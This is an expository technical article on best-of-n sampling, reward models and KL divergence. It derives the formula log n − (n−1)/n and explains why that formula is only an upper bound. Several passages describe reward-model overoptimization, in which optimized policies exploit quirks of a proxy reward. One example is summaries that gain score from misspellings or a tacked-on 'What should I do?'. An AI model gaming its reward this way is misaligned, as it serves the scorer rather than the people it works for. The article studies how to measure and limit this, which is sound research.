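# Best-of-n sampling as a bounded and measurable amount of optimization

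## Best-of-n sampling, reward models and KL divergence

Best-of-n sampling is a method for getting better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model answers the same prompt n times, a second model scores the answers, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The method is also called reranking or rejection sampling, though some writers reserve "rejection sampling" for a variant that then trains the model on the highest-scoring answers. Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques.

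Researchers also use best-of-n to study what goes wrong when someone optimizes a score too far, since the score is nearly always an imperfect stand-in for what people want. The method is convenient for this because it has only one setting, n, and increasing n optimizes the score harder.

### One prompt, n answers

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts. One post is by a twenty-year-old woman with two jobs. She forgot to give one boss her schedule from the other job, so she got no shifts that week, and she asks how to make amends with that boss, whom she finds intimidating. The model has to summarize the post in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words).

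A language model samples one token after another at random from probabilities it computes, so the same post yields different summaries on different runs. Suppose n is 4. The first summary gives her shifts in the wrong week, a mistake that one of the team's models actually made. The second is accurate but omits her question. The third covers the forgotten schedule, the lost week and the question. The fourth covers them too, but clumsily. A reward model takes in the post with each summary in turn and outputs a single number each time. If the numbers are −0.3, 0.2, 1.1 and 0.7 (invented for this example), best-of-4 returns the third summary and discards the others.

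*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines best-of-n sampling formally. A policy is a rule that gives, for each prompt, a probability to every possible answer. The reference policy is the model before any optimization against the reward. Best-of-n sampling draws n independent answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. Because the draws are random, the returned answer is random too, so the procedure defines a new policy. For n = 1, this is the reference policy. As n grows, high-reward answers become more likely and low-reward answers less likely. No neural network stores the new probabilities, but they are well defined, so one can ask how far they are from the reference policy's probabilities.

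### Where the score comes from

People can pick the better of two summaries, even though nobody knows how to write down a formula for a good one, so developers train reward models on these choices. They take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and fit it to a large set of comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons.

The fit usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that a judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability

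σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Summaries with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring summary about a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 about 88%. In the example above, the third summary leads the fourth by 0.4, so the model predicts that about 60% of judgments would favor it. The training loss for each comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Here the loss is 0.51 if the labeler picks the third summary and 0.91 if the labeler picks the fourth. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, that comparisons can reveal only relative rewards. The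 zero point is therefore a convention, and Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written summaries.

The reward model can only be a proxy for human judgment, for several reasons. The labels are noisy. In the summarization project, two researchers comparing the same summaries agreed only about 73% of the time. The model also has limited capacity and is trained on a modest number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries. And it learns to reward features that correlate with quality in the training data but aren't quality themselves. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved a summary. When the edits also made the summary shorter, their larger reward model scored the edited version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while human evaluators preferred it about three-quarters of the time.

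In a stranger case, the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries of Reddit posts. The posts came from a part of the site where people share embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. The smaller of the two reward models scored the altered version higher about two times in three. Best-of-n sampling with this reward model would favor summaries with the pointless question whenever the reference policy produced one.

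Experiments on such failures distinguish the proxy reward, which is the score being optimized, from the gold reward, which is the truth that score is supposed to track. Human judgments can serve as the gold reward, but they are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) instead. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. The gold reward for any answer can then be computed with one run of a network. However, it is true only by stipulation, because a large reward model has faults of its own and the setup cannot detect them.

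### KL divergence, by hand

To say how far a new policy has moved from the reference policy, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Fix a prompt, write p(y) for the probability that the reference policy gives to answer y, and q(y) for the probability under the optimized policy. Then

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) ),

with the sum running over all possible answers. For each answer, take the log of how much likelier the optimization has made it, and average these logs with the optimized policy's own probabilities as weights. With many prompts, one averages again over the prompts.

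The smallest interesting case, which Beirami and colleagues also use, is a model with only two possible answers, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. Under best-of-2, the bad answer comes out only if both draws are bad, which happens a quarter of the time, so the probabilities move from 50/50 to 75/25.

| Answer | Before (p) | After (q) | log(q/p) | q · log(q/p) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
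| Good | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.405 | 0.304 |
| Bad | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.693 | −0.173 |
| Sum | | | | 0.131 |

The KL divergence is 0.131 nats. A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, just as a bit is used with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Individual rows can be negative, as the second is here, but their sum is never negative and is zero only if the two policies are identical.

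An OpenAI post on the mathematics of optimizing proxies gives an example that shows how large a nat is. Suppose someone marks a set of acceptable answers and draws from the reference policy until one falls inside the set. The KL divergence of this procedure is the negative log of the probability that a single draw is acceptable. It is 0.69 nats if the set is the top half of all answers, 2.3 for the top tenth, and 4.6 for the top hundredth. Ten nats corresponds to a set that one draw in 22,000 hits. The KL divergence is therefore a logarithmic measure of selectiveness, and the post describes it as "how much optimization we have done".

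Swapping p and q changes the KL divergence. The difference is small in the toy model, 0.144 against 0.131, but it can be enormous. The standard direction, from the optimized policy to the reference policy, averages over the answers that the optimized policy gives. An answer adds a lot to the total if the optimized policy produces it often and the reference policy hardly ever does. Those answers are the most worrying because the reward model learned from text resembling the reference policy's output, and its scores are least reliable on other text. This direction is also easy to estimate during training, by sampling from the model being trained and averaging the difference between each sample's log-probabilities under the two models.

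The opposite direction averages over the reference policy's answers, and what it mostly registers is how thoroughly the new policy has stopped giving the poor ones. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists bounds for best-of-n both ways round. In the standard direction the bound is log n − (n−1)/n, and in the other it is n − 1 − log n. For n = 100 they come to 3.6 nats and 94.4 nats. Nearly all of the second number reflects the fact that best-of-100 practically never returns an answer of middling score, which is no cause for concern. (If a policy gave up some answer entirely, the second number would be infinite.)

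### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

The other common way to optimize the same score is reinforcement learning, which, unlike best-of-n, changes the model's weights. Comparisons with best-of-n usually use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the weights to make answers with better-than-expected scores more likely and the rest less likely, while limiting how far one update can shift the probabilities. The updated model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats for thousands of answers or many more.

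A limit on each step does not limit the sum of the steps, and after enough of them the model can be a long way from where it started. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty from the reward. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, an answer y earns

r(y) − β · log( q(y) / p(y) ),

where β sets the strength. Averaged over the model's own answers, the second term is β times the KL divergence from the table above, hence the name KL penalty. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become ten times likelier than it was under the reference policy loses 0.23 points of reward. The team gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model from settling on a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model learned to judge. Lambert describes it as the most popular such restraint, present in most implementations as of 2026.

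There is an exact answer to the question of which policy PPO with a KL penalty is looking for. Among all conceivable policies, the one with the highest average of reward minus penalty is

q*(y) = p(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the tilted policy: the reference policy, with every answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward. A large β leaves the reference policy almost as it was, and a small one piles the probability onto the top-scoring answers. If the good answer in the toy model has reward 1 and the bad one 0, then β = 0.91 tilts 50/50 into 75/25. No policy with the same KL divergence earns more expected reward than the tilted policy does. For a real language model nobody can compute Z, since the sum runs over every possible text, and PPO is a practical way of getting near the target.

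Best-of-n and reinforcement learning also use compute at different stages. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter model with PPO, but afterwards each summary took only one run of the model. Best-of-n needs no training beyond the reward model, but every query requires generating and scoring n answers. The extra compute per query can still be worthwhile. With WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, OpenAI found that best-of-64 beat the version trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps in part because 64 attempts visit many more websites than one.

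### Too much of a good score

Both methods raise the proxy reward, and at first they usually raise the gold reward too, since a decent proxy is right more often than wrong about ordinary answers. Overoptimization is the later stage, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

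Stiennon and colleagues deliberately overoptimized an early reward model by training policies against it with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Labelers found that light optimization improved the summaries but heavy optimization made them worse than before, and eventually higher predicted quality went with lower actual quality. For a post by a 28-year-old in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, the overoptimized summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and goes on to describe negative effects on his fitness and add a plea for help. Summaries of unrelated posts, about a broken fridge or a secretive girlfriend, share its structure and misspellings. The researchers point out that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post, which suggests that the policy had found a style that this reward model scored highly and people would not, rather than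 simply breaking down.

Overoptimization differs from overfitting. According to Lambert, an overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimized model improves on the proxy even for new prompts, but the proxy itself is a faulty measure. Testing on new prompts with the same reward model would therefore not reveal the problem.

Whether a given reward model is safe to use thus depends on how hard someone intends to optimize it, so we need a numerical measure of optimization. The methods' own parameters don't provide a common one, because there is no obvious way to convert between an n of 64 and a β of 0.05, and the effect of a given β changes if all the rewards are doubled. KL divergence from the reference policy is the usual candidate, and Gao and colleagues put it on the horizontal axis of their plots. It is especially convenient for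 best-of-n, because the literature has long computed it from n alone, without running the model. The question is whether KL divergence is a good enough measure of how much a score has been optimized that plotting the score's failures against it shows where they begin.

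## How the formula log n − (n−1)/n is derived

The KL divergence of best-of-n is an average over every text the model might write, but if no two answers ever tie, it doesn't depend on the model, the prompt or the reward model. This is because it can be calculated using only how each answer ranks among everything the reference policy might have written.

### From answers to quantiles

For a given prompt, the quantile u of an answer is the share of reference-policy answers that score no higher than it. A summary at quantile 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of the summaries that the reference policy would write for the same post. The answer with the highest reward also has the highest quantile, so best-of-n would return the same answer if we replaced every reward with its quantile. Stiennon and colleagues count it as a benefit of best-of-n that transforming the rewards has no effect as long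 as their order stays the same.

The derivation assumes that ties have probability zero, so scores must vary continuously and the model must never write the same answer twice. The quantile of a random answer is then uniform between 0 and 1. For example, the chance of a quantile of 0.3 or less is exactly 0.3, because those answers are by definition the lowest-scoring 30%.

The derivation assumes for now that ties never happen. No language model meets this assumption exactly, because it builds texts of limited length from a finite vocabulary and can always produce the same text twice. The toy model with one good and one bad answer violates the assumption badly, and best-of-2 moves it by 0.131 nats, while the formula gives 0.193.

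### The highest of n quantiles

Drawing n answers now amounts to drawing n independent uniform numbers, and best-of-n keeps the largest. The largest is at most u only if all n of them are, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating uⁿ gives n·u^(n−1), the probability density of the largest quantile.

The quantile of a single draw has density 1 everywhere, so n·u^(n−1) is also the factor by which best-of-n changes the probability of an answer at quantile u. The factor includes n because any of the n draws can produce the answer, and u^(n−1) is the probability that the other n−1 draws all score lower. With n = 4, the very best answer becomes 4 times as likely, an answer at quantile 0.9 becomes 2.9 times as likely, the median answer becomes half as likely, and an answer at quantile 0.2 becomes only 0.03 times as likely. The probability is unchanged at quantile 0.63.

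The KL divergence is the average log of this factor, taken over the answers that best-of-n returns:

KL = E[ log( n·u^(n−1) ) ] = log n + (n−1) · E[log u].

All that remains is the average of log u when u is the largest of n uniform numbers. Integration by parts gives

E[log u] = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log u du = [ uⁿ · log u ]₀¹ − ∫₀¹ u^(n−1) du = 0 − 1/n.

There is also a way to see this without the integral. If u is uniform, then −log u follows the exponential distribution with mean 1, the distribution of the waiting time for a random event that occurs once a minute on average. The largest u has the smallest −log u, so the quantity we want is the waiting time for the first of n such events. With n independent processes running at once, the first event comes after 1/n of a minute on average. (*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* also works with exponential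 variables, and its proof reduces to the same integral.) Either way,

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

| n | log n | (n−1)/n | KL divergence in nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 0.88 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 0.98 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 |

Doubling n adds log 2 − 1/(2n) nats, which is 0.57 nats for the step from 4 to 8 and very close to 0.69 for every doubling after 64 or so. At large n, gaining one more nat takes about 2.72 times as many answers, so the number of answers needed grows exponentially with the divergence. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) stopped at n = 12,500, which is about 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many answers for 1,000 prompts took them roughly 700 hours on an A100, a data-center GPU. One more nat would have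 taken about 34,000 answers per prompt and, at the same rate, 1,900 GPU-hours.

The same substitution also gives the KL divergence in the opposite direction, n − 1 − log n, which is much larger. In that case u is uniform, so the average of log u is −1 instead of −1/n.

### What drops out

The formula does not contain the reward values. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of 3.17 nats on a prompt where all the answers score within 0.1 of each other, and also on one where the scores range from −5 to 5 with a long tail of terrible answers. The KL divergence therefore stays the same when it is averaged over prompts or when a larger language model is used.

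The formula also does not depend on the quality of the reward model, which matters more for studying reward hacking. It measures how strongly answers are selected, whatever they are selected for. If each answer's score is computed from its letters by an arbitrary recipe, unrelated to how good the answer is, best-of-64 is still 3.17 nats from the reference policy. Returning the lowest-scoring of 64 answers gives the same distance, because its density is the same curve reflected.

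Statisticians knew the general fact long before anyone applied it to language models. They call the k-th smallest of n random draws an order statistic, so the output of best-of-n corresponds to the n-th. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Zahedi (2004), in *Information properties of order statistics and spacings*, showed that the KL divergence between an order statistic and the distribution behind the data is "distribution free", meaning that one can compute it from uniform draws whatever the real distribution is. Salmasi and Yari (2015), in *Information Properties of Generalized Order Statistics and Renyie Information*, extended this to a wider family that includes record values, and wrote the divergence as minus the entropy of the corresponding uniform order statistic. (The entropy of a density f is −∫ f log f, a measure of how spread out it is.)

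This allows an independent check. *Entropic CLT for Order Statistics* (2022), a paper on how order statistics approach the bell curve, gives an exact formula for the entropy of the k-th uniform order statistic, using factorials and the sums 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. When k = n, nearly all the terms cancel, leaving −log n + (n−1)/n, which is the negative of the best-of-n formula.

### Why it is less than log n

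Informally, best-of-n picks an answer from the top 1/n of the distribution. This suggests that its KL divergence from the original distribution is log n, a guess that the OpenAI post on the mathematics of optimizing proxies calls roughly correct. A random draw from exactly the top 1/n does have a KL divergence of log n, because it makes every answer there n times as likely. For n = 64, that is 4.16 nats, compared with 3.17 for best-of-64.

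Best-of-n has a KL divergence below log n because it selects less sharply than the informal description, a choice from the top 1/n of answers, implies. Only the very best answer becomes n times as likely, and the factor is smaller for lower-ranked answers. Under best-of-64, an answer 1/64 below the top, at quantile 0.984, becomes about 24 times as likely. The log of 24 is about 3.2, one nat less than the log of 64, and the answers best-of-64 returns lie at roughly this quantile on average. The informal description is wrong in more than a third of cases, because the chance that all 64 draws miss the top 1/64 is (63/64)^64, or 36%. For large n, the corresponding chance approaches 1/e, about 37%.

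Best-of-64 has a lower divergence than random draws from the top 1/64 of the distribution, but it also selects less strongly. Its answers lie on average 1/65 of the distribution below the top, about twice as far as the 1/128 average for those random draws.

### How often best-of-n wins

KL divergence is hard to picture, so researchers often also report a win rate, which is the probability that a best-of-n answer scores higher than a single answer from the reference policy. If there are no ties, the win rate also depends only on n, and it can be derived without calculus.

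Draw n+1 answers from the reference policy and set one aside at random as the opponent. The best of the remaining n is the best-of-n answer. All n+1 draws come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest-scoring one. Best-of-n loses only if that one happens to be the opponent, which has probability 1/(n+1). The win rate is therefore

n / (n+1).

The win rate n/(n+1) is also the average quantile of the returned answer, because an answer's quantile is its chance of beating a fresh draw. Best-of-4 wins 80% of the time, best-of-8 89% and best-of-64 98.5%. If ties are possible, n/(n+1) becomes an upper bound, as Beirami and colleagues prove. These wins are scored by the same reward model that selected the answer, so a win rate of 98.5% doesn't mean that people would prefer the answer 98.5% of the time.

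At large n, the win rate levels off while the KL divergence keeps growing. Going from 64 to 128 answers raises the win rate only from 98.5% to 99.2%, but it adds as much KL divergence as almost any other doubling. The win rate has little room left to rise because the best of 64 answers already beats a single draw from the reference policy almost every time.

Extra answers matter more against a stronger opponent. If we pool the n+m draws of best-of-n and best-of-m, the top one is equally likely to be any of them, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n+m). Best-of-128 beats best-of-64 two-thirds of the time, the same rate at which best-of-2 beats a single draw. In the Bradley–Terry model, where the difference between two scores determines the chance of winning, best-of-n has a score of exactly log n. For large n this is about the KL divergence plus one, so in a tournament of best-of-n policies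 judged by their own reward model, each extra nat of KL divergence would raise the score by about the same amount.

### From a footnote to common use

The formula appears in the language-model literature by 2020, when Stiennon and colleagues stated it without a derivation in a footnote in the appendix of their summarization paper. They used it in a table of the best-of-n policies that supplied some of the summaries their labelers compared, and described such policies as mildly optimized. The table lists 1.2 nats for n = 8, 3.2 for 64, 3.9 for 128, 4.5 for 256 and 5.2 for 512, with the note that the values are "computed analytically".

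The researchers drew the summaries in that table at temperature 0.7, which makes a model favor its more likely tokens. The formula gives the distance from whatever policy supplied the draws, so the table's distances are from the model at temperature 0.7. The distance from the same model at temperature 1, where it samples from its unmodified probabilities, would be different and can't be calculated from n alone.

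Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao explained the formula more publicly in the OpenAI post in April 2022. They presented it as exact for any distribution without point masses, meaning that no single answer has a positive probability. Beirami and colleagues later wrote that the derivation left this assumption "implicit", which seems a little harsh, since the post does name the condition. The difficulty is that every answer a language model can give is a point mass, so someone has to work out how small the masses must be for a given n.

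For a while, few people questioned whether the formula was exact. Gao and colleagues used it in their experiments later in 2022, and the next year Coste and colleagues defined the KL distance of best-of-n as log n − (n−1)/n. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* lists six works that took the equality for granted. It shows that the equality would hold if there were infinitely many possible answers, each answer had a different reward, and the distribution function of the rewards were continuous and strictly increasing.

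Earlier papers stated the formula as an equality, but Beirami and colleagues proved that for a model with finitely many answers it is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes the equality as an earlier claim that this proof corrected. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also uses the formula as an upper bound, in a proof connecting best-of-n to reinforcement learning with a KL constraint.

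## Why the formula is only an upper bound

The toy model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad, shows how far off the formula can be. Best-of-n returns the bad answer with probability 1/2ⁿ. Beirami and colleagues work out the KL divergence as

KL = log 2 − h(1/2ⁿ),

where h(x) = −x log x − (1−x) log(1−x) is the binary entropy. It measures how uncertain a coin toss is if one side comes up with probability x. It equals log 2 for a fair coin and falls to 0 as the outcome becomes certain.

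For n = 4, the bad answer has a 1-in-16 chance and h is 0.23, so the KL divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. As n grows, the divergence approaches a limit of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula already exceeds that limit at n = 5 and keeps growing without bound. The divergence levels off because best-of-8 already returns the good answer 255 times out of 256, so further draws can barely change the distribution.

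The more answers a model can give, the larger n can get before extra samples stop turning up better ones. The table compares the formula with the exact divergence for models with 2 and with 100 equally likely answers, each with a different score.

| n | Formula | 2 answers | 100 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 3.16 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 4.60 |
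| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.69 | 4.61 |

With 100 answers, the formula is almost exact up to n = 64 and more than twice the true value at n = 60,000.

### The exact distribution

Beirami and colleagues give the probability of every answer under best-of-n exactly, for any model with finitely many answers and no two answers with the same score. Write F(y) for the probability that a draw from the reference policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) for the probability that it scores strictly lower. The two differ by p(y), the probability of drawing y itself. Best-of-n returns y with probability

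F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

The probability that all n draws score no higher than y is F(y)ⁿ. The second term subtracts the cases where all of them score strictly lower, because y isn't among the draws in those cases. The difference is the probability that y is the highest-scoring draw. For n = 1 the expression reduces to p(y).

In this example, a model has three possible answers, with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. (The paper uses the same model for another purpose.) Best-of-4 changes these probabilities as follows.

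| Answer | p | F⁻ | F | Best-of-4 | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.648 | 1.08 |
| Best | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.344 | 3.44 |

The KL divergence is 0.45 nats, again well below 0.64.

### Why merging quantiles loses divergence

In the tie-free derivation, every answer has its own quantile u, and best-of-n multiplies the answer's probability by n·u^(n−1). An answer that the model gives with positive probability instead covers an interval of quantiles, from F⁻(y) to F(y). The middle answer in the table covers 0.3 to 0.9. With n = 4, the factor rises from 0.11 to 2.9 over that interval, but the answer has only one probability, so best-of-4 multiplies it by the average factor, 1.08.

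Averaging in this way never increases the KL divergence. If t is the factor, the divergence is the average of t·log t under the reference policy. The graph of t·log t curves upwards, so its average over an interval is at least its value at the average t. Beirami and colleagues apply this to each answer's interval and add up the results. The sum over the unmerged quantiles is log n − (n−1)/n, so the true divergence can't be larger.

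The proof also gives the exact size of the gap. When best-of-n returns a given answer, the highest sampled quantile lies within that answer's interval, and its distribution there has some KL divergence from uniform. The gap is the average of these divergences, weighted by how often best-of-n returns each answer. In the toy model with n = 2, the lower half of the quantiles contributes 0.048 nats and the upper half 0.014, which add up to the difference between the formula's 0.193 and the true 0.131.

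This is a case of the data processing inequality. Putting two random quantities through the same procedure can't increase the KL divergence between them. KL divergence can be thought of as a measure of how easily an observer could tell two policies apart from their output, and rounding all the output in the same way can't make that easier. Here the two quantities are a random quantile and the highest of n random quantiles, and the procedure is looking up which answer each quantile belongs to.

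In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Youssef Mroueh proves the bound this way, but with exponential variables instead of uniform ones. An increasing function maps an exponential variable to a reward with the right distribution. Because the function preserves order, it maps the largest of n exponential variables to the highest of n rewards. The divergence of the largest variable from a single one is log n − (n−1)/n, and neither the step from variable to reward nor the step from reward to text can increase it.

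The data processing inequality holds for many other measures of distance, so Mroueh bounds those as well. One is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of answers. It is at most 0.47 for best-of-4 and 0.92 for best-of-64. In the toy model it is 0.44 for best-of-4 and does not exceed 0.5 for any n.

### Different answers with the same score

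Mroueh's proof also drops the requirement that no two answers share a score. It requires only that best-of-n preserve the reference policy's relative probabilities among answers with the same score, which it does if it breaks ties at random.

Ties of this kind are common when the score comes from a test rather than a reward model. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write programs and ran tests on each one, scoring it either as pass or fail or by the share of tests it passed. Consider a pass-or-fail score and a problem on which one program in five passes. Even if the model never writes the same program twice, there are only two scores. Best-of-n passes with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ, but it doesn't change the relative probabilities among the passing programs or among the failing ones. The KL divergence is 0.92 nats for n = 8, against the formula's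 1.20. For n = 64 it is 1.61, against 3.17, and a larger n can't raise it above log 5, which is about 1.61.

The formula can be inaccurate even when the model produces a large variety of texts. A model that reasons at length before answering will almost never produce the same reasoning twice, but if the score depends only on whether the final answer is right, the divergence can't exceed the negative log of the model's success rate.

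### How large the gap gets

Beirami and colleagues bound the gap between the formula and the true divergence from above by

2n(n−1) · Σ p(y)².

The sum is the probability that two independent draws give the same answer. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs among n draws, so the bound equals four times the expected number of matching pairs. This makes it easy to use. If someone draws 64 answers for each of many prompts and finds on average one matching pair per 100 prompts, the formula is too high by at most about 0.04 nats on average. (The result is for scores without ties, so different texts with equal scores need separate attention.)

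If no answer has a probability above δ, the gap is at most 2n(n−1)δ. With δ at one in a million, this bound is 0.008 nats for n = 64 and 2 nats for n = 1,000. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 nats for n = 60,000 would require a δ of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. Probabilities this small are normal for all but very short texts. A 48-token summary in which every token had probability one half would have a probability of 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵.

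The bound on the gap is often far too large. For 100 equally likely answers and n = 64, the bound is 81 nats, while the actual gap is 0.02 nats. A small bound shows that the formula is accurate, but the formula can also be accurate when the bound is large.

A lower bound on the gap depends on ε, the probability of the highest-scoring answer. Beirami and colleagues show that the gap grows at least like log(nε), so it has no limit as n increases with ε fixed. A result in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) helps explain why. They study soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n draws at random with weights that grow exponentially with the reward. It becomes ordinary best-of-n when the weights become extreme. They prove that this policy is never further from the reference policy than the policy it approaches as n goes to infinity.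 Ordinary best-of-n approaches a policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer, which is at a distance of log(1/ε) from the reference policy. The formula is close to log n − 1 for large n, so the gap must be at least about log(nε) − 1. For ε = 0.01 and n = 60,000, this gives 5.4 nats, which agrees with the table.

The formula is close when n times the probability of the answers that best-of-n actually returns is much less than 1. The probability of the highest-scoring answer isn't enough to judge this, because best-of-n may rarely return that answer. In one of Beirami and colleagues' constructed examples, a model has five answers. The best has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the others are equally likely. At n = 100, best-of-n almost never finds the best answer and nearly always returns the second-best. The divergence is 1.4 nats, while the formula gives 3.6. The divergence then hardly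 changes until n reaches the thousands, when the best answer starts to turn up. It is 5.7 nats at n = 10,000 and eventually 9.2. The formula is smooth in n, so it can't follow these steps.

A related bound applies to blockwise best-of-n, which draws n continuations of a fixed length, keeps the one with the highest score and continues from it. Its KL divergence is at most the formula's value times the average number of blocks. For a 48-token summary in blocks of 16 tokens with n = 4, the bound is 1.9 nats, compared with 0.64 for selecting among whole summaries. Sampled short blocks repeat much more often than sampled whole summaries, so this bound is probably looser.

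### Estimating the true divergence

Nobody can list all the answers of a real language model, so the exact distribution is out of reach. But a language model does report the probability of any text it has produced, as the product of its token probabilities. Beirami and colleagues use this for an estimator. Run best-of-n, take the probability ε of the returned answer, and compute

d(ε) = (1−ε)ⁿ · [ log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n ] + (1 − (1−ε)ⁿ) · log[ (1 − (1−ε)ⁿ) / ε ].

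The estimate is then the average of d over many runs. The expression for d treats the returned answer as the best possible one, which alone occupies the quantiles from 1−ε to 1. The first term is the contribution of everything below that interval, assuming no answer there repeats, and the second is the exact contribution of the interval itself. d is almost equal to log n − (n−1)/n when ε is tiny, and close to log(1/ε) when nε is large. In the toy model with n = 4, the estimate is 0.50 nats, while the true value is 0.46 and the formula gives 0.64.

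If ε is the probability of the highest-scoring answer, d(ε) is a proven upper bound on the divergence. In practice, we can't be sure that the returned answer is the highest-scoring one possible, so the estimator uses the probability of whichever answer was returned. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimator's average is still an upper bound. They haven't proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of random numerical trials. They did prove that the estimate always lies between zero and the formula's value.

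They also offer a simpler estimator, the average of log[(1 − (1−ε)ⁿ)/ε], and prove that it is an upper bound on the divergence. When answers don't repeat, it is too high by (n−1)/n, which is nearly one nat for large n. The work by Phan and colleagues leads to another proven bound, which doesn't need the model's probabilities. Their estimator for soft best-of-n is log n minus the entropy of the weights on the n draws. For ordinary best-of-n this becomes log(n/k), where k is the number of draws that share the top score, and its average over many batches is an upper bound on the divergence. In the toy model it gives 0.68 nats for n = 4, which is worse than the formula, but 0.70 for n = 64, where the true divergence is 0.69 and the formula gives 3.17. Without repeats or ties, k is always 1 and the bound is log n. Both this average and the old formula are upper bounds, so anyone who wants a guarantee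 can compute both and use the smaller.

Phan and colleagues tested how many batches the average needs. On artificial distributions, 16 batches of n draws gave a reliable upper bound, and 64 gave an estimate close to the true average. They tested soft best-of-n, but the log(n/k) version requires only counting.

### From uniform alphabets to the capital of France

Beirami and colleagues first tested their estimator on models with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 equally likely answers, where they could compute the true divergence. The divergence levels off when n is about as large as the number of answers, and the estimator follows it closely. In examples with very unequal probabilities, the average estimate was still accurate, but single estimates varied a lot because d depends on whether the draws include a rare answer.

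They then used Gemma 2 9B, a Google model trained to follow instructions, at temperature 1. They chose four prompts by hand from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. Two of them, a question about the function of a computer motherboard and a request for three tips for staying healthy, can be answered in many different ways. The other two, a request to turn "It is going to rain tomorrow" into a yes/no question and the question "What is the capital of France?", allow very little variation. The score was the answer's log probability under the model itself, and in a second round it was the answer's negative length, which rewards brevity.

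For the two prompts with the least varied answers, the formula was clearly too high when n was only about 20. The new estimator stayed close to a tighter bound computed from 100 samples. The exact divergence is unknown, so this compares two approximations. The first score is also an unfavorable case for the formula, because the highest-scoring answer is by construction the most probable one.

Suppose the model answers "The capital of France is Paris." 90% of the time, and this is the highest-scoring answer. Then best-of-n can move at most log(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats, from the reference policy, however large n is. For n = 64 the formula gives 3.17 nats, about thirty times that limit. If the bare word "Paris" scores highest instead, and the model writes it only 1% of the time, the limit is 4.6 nats, and the formula is much less wrong at n = 64. The gap between the formula and the actual divergence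 therefore depends on both the prompt and the score.

### The win rate

Repeated answers lower the win rate too, because two identical answers tie, and a tie counts as half a win. In the toy model, best-of-4 has a win rate of 72% against the reference policy instead of the 80% that n/(n+1) gives. As n grows, the win rate approaches 75% rather than 100%, because best-of-n almost always gives the good answer and the reference policy gives the same answer half the time.

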